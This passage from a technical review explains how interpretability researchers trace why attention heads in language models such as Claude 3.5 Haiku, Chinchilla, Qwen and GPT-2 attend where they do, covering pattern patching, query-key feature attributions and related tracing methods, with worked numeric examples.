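|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% | 2.6% |

The value term matters more in all three models. Again, the losses from removing each term separately don't sum to the loss from removing both. In Qwen, the separate losses total 53 points, but removing both terms loses 47. In LLaMA, the separate losses total 16.5 points, and removing both loses 19.5. Zou and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear computation in later layers.

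Removing the pattern term is a weaker test than freezing the pattern, because it leaves in the interaction between the changes in pattern and value. Suppose a gate head's attention to the affected position rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and the value score there rises from 0 to 5. The pattern term is zero because the old value score was zero. The value term, as Zou and colleagues define it, is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. With the old pattern, the same change in value would have contributed only 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so the other 0.4 depends on the shift in attention.

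A second experiment suggests that this interaction is sizeable. Zou and colleagues removed the part of the gate heads' attention scores that came from changed keys, which moves the pattern back towards its original state without altering the values. The resulting loss was 16 points in Qwen, 4 in LLaMA and 25 in Gemma, compared with 10, 2 and 10 for subtracting the pattern term. Subtracting the value term still causes the largest loss, at 44, 15 and 70 points, but some of that loss is due to attention and values jointly. Freezing the gate heads' patterns completely would show how large that joint part is.

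For the router heads, Zou and colleagues changed only the pattern. They injected a concept at one word, then forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token just after a different word. Qwen named that second word in 63% of trials and the word with the injection in 2%. In LLaMA, the figures were 70% and 4%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, at 36% and 28%, and when its labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, it named the word with the injection more often. The forced attention weight of one is also more extreme than these heads would normally produce.

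It makes sense that gate and router heads differ in this way. No position held the injected concept before, so a gate head can pick it up only through a changed value. A router head needs only to attend to a different label, since the labels are in the prompt from the start. Zou and colleagues group router heads with the decision heads that Sun and colleagues studied under persuasion, because both affect the answer through which position they attend to.

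### Attention that only a learned intervention raises

A large loss from freezing patterns may be due more to the intervention than to the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares two ways of copying information from one run into another. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual-stream vector at one place. The other method copies only the vector's component along a single direction, which is trained to make the model give the answer from the run being copied.

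Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models, even though the direction is only part of the vector. Freezing all later attention patterns to those of the unpatched run removed 58% of this excess, summed over all places. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect under the same freeze.

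In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies a film review, and the patch copies information from a second review at the verb in layer 10. Patching the whole state moves the answer by 9% of the full difference between the two reviews, while patching along the learned direction moves it by 86%. With attention frozen, patching along the learned direction also moves it by only 9%.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two runs' states at some position differ by Δ = (6, 0), and a head's attention score for that position has gradient g = (0, 4) with respect to the state. Patching the whole state changes the score by g · Δ = 0, because the score doesn't depend on the entry that differs. Patching only the component of Δ along d = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between g and Δ, moves the state by (3, 3) and raises the score by 12. That would raise an attention weight of 0.001 to 0.994.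 The score rises because the patch adds 3 to the second entry, where the two runs agree.

The 90% of the effect that survives frozen patterns in whole-state patching is evidence that values carry information in ordinary computation. When patterns are frozen, information from a patched position other than the last can reach the answer only through values. The results for learned directions suggest caution about any intervention trained to produce a particular output, including the linear map that steers Ouro. That map's dependence on attention patterns may partly reflect what training found effective, and the dependence might be smaller for a change that arises naturally between two prompts. This doubt applies less to the refusal vector of Cheng and colleagues, because they computed it by subtracting averages and did not train it to change the output.

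## Tracing a changed pattern to queries and keys

A pattern patch can show that an answer changed because a head attended somewhere else, but not why its attention moved. To find out, one can divide the change in an attention score between the query and the key. Leaving out the division by √d, the change in the score for position j is

Δzⱼ = q′ · Δkⱼ + Δq · kⱼ

The key term, q′ · Δkⱼ, is the effect of changing the key while holding the query at its new value. The query term, Δq · kⱼ, is the effect of changing the query while holding the key at its old value. In this version, the key term includes the interaction.

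When two prompts differ only near the end, as with "one:" and "happy:", the keys at all earlier positions are identical, so only the query term can change how attention is distributed among those positions. Reversing the labels changes the keys at the label positions and may also change the query.

### Products of features

Knowing that a query changed doesn't explain much when the query is a list of 64 or 128 numbers. A sparse autoencoder can make the explanation more informative. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People label the features by reading the passages where they are active.

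If both the query position and the key position are sums of features, multiplying out the dot product gives one term for every pair:

score = Σᵢ Σₙ fᵢ gₙ Sᵢₙ + terms with biases and errors

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, gₙ is the activation of feature n at the key position, and Sᵢₙ is a number that depends only on the head's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the expansion with its bias terms. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the key-side bias does not affect the pattern, because adding the same vector to every key never does. The query-side bias does affect the pattern, because it can favour some key features over others whatever the current token is.

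Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these terms QK attributions and use them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts mentions visits to an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". The model continues it with "Sue". They found two separate matches between the final "Mary" and the earlier "Sue", with little contribution from the cross terms. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

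| Query-side feature (activation) | Key-side feature at "Sue" (activation) | S | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | token after "Mary" (1.5) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle (1) | token after "Mary" (1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The score is 4.0. Changing the final "Mary" to "Jane" removes the first product and lowers the score to 1.0 through the query term. Changing the earlier "Mary" to "Jane" removes the same product through the key term.

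Changing both names leaves the score at 4.0 if the model has equivalent features for "Jane". But the formula gives a query term of −3.0, because the new query doesn't match the old key, and a key term of +3.0, because the new key restores the match. If the keys change first, the signs reverse. Averaging the two orders gives zero for both terms, which is sensible because the head is doing the same thing with a different name.

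### What a graph with frozen attention leaves out

Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to fill a gap in attribution graphs, a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The nodes of an attribution graph are features active on one prompt, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. To make these contributions add up, the method freezes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The graph can then show what heads moved between positions, but not why they attended to those positions.

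On some prompts, this omits nearly everything of interest. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to that prediction. The edge shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

Anthropic's researchers had already identified this as their main open problem. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues write that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, "All of the interesting logic" is in choosing which answer to attend to. They tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features directly from the attention patterns. With one-dimensional features, they struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately without using too many features at once. About a thousand features accounted for nearly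 all of the reconstruction, and these handled induction, which is continuing a sequence that has appeared before.

To use QK attributions, one also has to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, which is the part of an edge that one head carries:

head loading = a · fₛ · fₜ · (wₛW_OV · wₜ)

The weight a is the head's attention from the target position to the source position. The activations of the source and target features are fₛ and fₜ, and their directions are wₛ and wₜ. Apart from the factor fₜ, the loading is the same product of attention weight and value score as before, with a feature in the next layer in place of the answer direction. A head can therefore have a high loading because it attends strongly to the source or because its OV map effectively turns the source feature into the target feature.

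This calculation would be impractical on the original graphs, where an edge can span many layers and the number of chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. An edge is then the sum of its head loadings, a part that goes through the MLP, and a part that stays in the residual stream. However, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

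### Induction and antonyms

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads first attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, because "first name" features in the query match "title preceding name" features in the key. These heads record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", because their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

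To test this, the researchers picked the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. They left the value vectors unchanged, so the intervention directly changed only the attention pattern. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

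Freezing the patterns of all the other heads cut the number of heads needed by more than half, so the mechanism may be less spread out than it first appeared. Kamath and colleagues suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally", the kind of self-repair that complicates single-head swaps.

When a model produces an antonym, the reversal of meaning may come from a head's values. For the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), Haiku answers "grand". The graph has edges from "small" features to "large" features, carried by a limited set of heads. The meaning reverses along those edges, but the heads also have to become active at the right moment, and "opposite" features in the query help activate them.

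Inhibiting those query features made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to predict "petit" itself and French near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. So the model needs the pattern to produce an antonym, even though the pattern doesn't turn "small" into "large".

### Multiple choice in two models

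Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku which year World War II ended, giving 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that matter attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature in the key. According to Luger and colleagues, the matching query feature indicates that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also contributes, so these heads always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when a question calls for one.

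The researchers changed the keys by lowering the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, either alone or while raising it on the tokens of A or C. The resulting changes in the model's answer supported their account.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), an older study of a different model, found almost the reverse arrangement. It examined Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind that chose the correct letter 68% of the time on the MMLU benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The researchers identified "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

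These heads attend to the letter and not to the text of the option. In "(B) 1945", the letter comes first, so its key can't contain any information about whether 1945 is right. To find out how the heads still pick the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into an average over many prompts, marked μ, and a deviation from it, marked δ:

q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

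The first two terms are the same for every letter, so they cannot favour one. The third would favour the right letter if the average query matched a general "correct" feature, but only the last term held significant information about the answer. The query must therefore contain information about which letter to attend to. Earlier heads, most prominently head 18 of layer 24, supply this information by attending from the last position to the text of the correct option.

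| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Query carries | an answer is due | which option is correct |
| Key carries | this option is correct | which option this is |
| If a different option becomes correct | the keys change | the query changes |

In both models, a pattern patch would show that the answer depends on where these heads attend. Only testing the query and key separately would distinguish the two mechanisms. The routing feature that Sun and colleagues found under persuasion is on the key side, like the one in Haiku. One model could use both mechanisms. Kamath and colleagues had guessed beforehand that Haiku attends to "1945" and that later heads use the result to find the letter "B", which would involve a changed query.

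Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions, and patching the resulting attention worked as well as patching the full version. They expected these dimensions to represent "Nth item in a list". But with random letters in place of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error), so part of what it represents is specific to the usual letters. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and although the values seemed intact, the heads barely attended to them.

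### Heads that check a statement

When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling a banana's colour and comparing it with the one given.

In the "yellow" prompt, the "yes" answer traces back to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and in the "red" prompt, "no" traces back to a "discordant statements" feature. Both features get strong input from "banana", but different sets of heads carry it. The input features at "banana" don't differ in a way that explains the result. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while pairing it with "red" does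 the opposite.

The answer is therefore already present in the attention patterns, before any later part of the model uses the heads' outputs. The two prompts are identical up to the colour word, so the key and value vectors at "banana" are the same in both. This means that the score for "banana" changes only because the query does, and any change in what the heads take from "banana" is due entirely to the pattern.

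To test this, the researchers lowered a "yellow" feature and raised a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up a single head's output could also reverse an answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect.

Concordance heads had to be steered more strongly to turn a no into a yes than discordance heads did to turn a yes into a no. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failure is enough to reject it. This is a guess based on that difference, and they call their overall picture of these heads preliminary.

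The same heads appear to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". In both cases, the query at "23" has a feature for numbers that are five apart, which matches "5" in the concordance heads and mismatches "6" in the discordance heads. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first. The eigenvalues of W_QK also tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, so the weights alone show that concordance heads generally respond to matches and discordance heads to mismatches.

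### Finding subspaces by contrast

QK attributions require a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by comparing keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that don't. For each set they average the outer product of query and key, a matrix that holds every entry of the query times every entry of the key:

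ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over mismatched pairs

Subtraction cancels anything the two sets share. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by importance, then gives the query and key directions that encode the chosen property.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads that had to match two hidden variables. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the variables shared dimensions and the method no longer separated them cleanly. In heads with enough dimensions, swapping the parts of two positions' keys that lay in the two recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other.

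The results were less complete in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Some heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Each of five categories took up one dimension. Exchanging keys within those five dimensions moved some but not all of the attention, and much more than exchanging them within five random dimensions.

Another set of prompts stated which of nine objects was in which box and asked about one object. For these prompts, the method found two or three dimensions for the order of the pairs and nine or ten for the object's identity. Swapping keys within either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping them within both moved most of it.

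These exchanges do not change the values, so they test only how the keys affect the pattern. Lee and colleagues also divide each attention score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder, and the remainder is visible on their example prompt. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the method attributes the shared part to whichever is removed first. Researchers must also decide in advance which property to look for, so the method can confirm a suspected reason for a head's attention but is unlikely to reveal an unexpected one.

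### Query, key and value routes

A complete trace would also identify the earlier components that supplied the query, the key and the value. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with a method called UNPACK. It starts from the answer's logit and passes credit backwards through the model, using only the activations of a single run. At each head, UNPACK splits the credit into query, key and value branches, then divides each branch's share among the components that wrote its input.

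They compared the results with the mechanism that Wang and colleagues had found by patching for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. In that mechanism, S-Inhibition heads are the middle heads that steer name movers away from the repeated name. The table shows how highly UNPACK ranked each group among the earlier heads that feed a branch, across 100 prompts.

| Branch | Source heads | Median rank | How often found |
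|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, query | S-Inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| Name movers, key | S-Inhibition | 10 | 48% |
| S-Inhibition, value | duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition, value | induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction, key | previous-token | 3 | 98% |

Wang and colleagues reported all of these connections except the name movers' key branch, which is included for comparison. UNPACK puts each reported connection in the right branch, but we can't use it to tell which branch matters most because Chen and colleagues give every branch a third of the credit in advance.

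The rankings also leave out the first layer, whose components make large contributions on any prompt. On prompts without a repeated name, the components from the known mechanism appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in layers 2 to 6, while the frequency of first-layer components hardly changed. A large contribution may therefore have nothing to do with the task.

Chen and colleagues rated each component by how much it makes later heads' attention scores vary between positions. In Pythia-6.9B, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the damage from hiding the component from all later attention layers. But hiding a component removes it from the values as well as from the queries and keys, so the damage may not come from changed attention patterns.

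*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces only the queries and keys. ACC++ breaks a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions and treats each earlier component's output along one direction as a candidate signal. It estimates how much each signal contributes to a chosen attention weight, then removes the strongest ones until that weight drops below a threshold. It searches for query signals and key signals separately. Because it recalculates the softmax after each removal, a signal counts only if it helps a position relative to other positions.

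An earlier version scored signals with a linear approximation instead. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ reduced the average trace from 7,086 connections to 215. Deleting some of these signals often measurably changed the model's performance but barely altered the residual stream.

The traces also show that a head can attend to the right word for different reasons. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 is a name mover that attends to the indirect object whether it is the first or second name. When the right name is second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the query matches that mark. When the right name is first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The query signals in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity.

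A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and another judged them. Based on a statistical test of those judgements, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. Their traces stop at MLP layers because the method doesn't explain what made an MLP produce a signal.

### Why a score does not explain a weight

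QK attributions add up to an attention score, but the head uses the attention weight, which also depends on every other score. Suppose "Sue" has a score of 4.0, as in the table, and 20 other positions score zero. "Sue" then gets 73% of the attention. If one of the others rises to 4.0, "Sue" drops to 43%, although its own score and the products that add up to it are unchanged.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that explaining why a head attended to one position may require understanding why it didn't attend to others. Their method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to identify the terms that lowered a competing position's score. Luger and colleagues make the same point about their tool. A head might attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, just by scoring A higher. Since they have studied only one pair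 of positions at a time, any such rule "would be invisible to us".

The logarithm of the ratio of two positions' attention weights exactly equals the difference between their scores, so subtracting one position's list of products from the other's shows which products gave the first position more weight. McDougall and colleagues made a similar comparison between two names in their work on copy suppression. With hundreds of positions, the researcher still has to choose which ones to compare.

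This kind of competition affects what heads write. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. On average, adding one copy of such a distractor at the start of a text lowered the activation of first-layer features, and adding more copies, up to four, lowered it further.

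Friedman and colleagues variously describe the share of features with a distractor as over a quarter, over a third and a majority, so the frequency is uncertain. The distractors also have negative value scores for the feature, so the drop comes from both reduced attention to the original word and the distractor's own output.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that fewer positions and heads are involved. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added gates that switch individual attention links on or off, and penalised links that stayed on. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B 0.44%, with only a slight increase in loss. Fewer heads then carry each connection between features, so the reason for the connection is easier to find. But the gates act after the softmax, so a position whose link is off can still take attention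 weight from other positions. An explanation of the retrained model also may not apply to the original.

The graphs also leave part of each activation unexplained, because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The remainder goes into error nodes, which have no interpretation. In the World War II question, the "correct answer" feature appears to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question. When Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how that information reached the option, error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The researchers can say that the heads attend to 1945 because the model has marked it as correct, but not how the model matched the date to the question.
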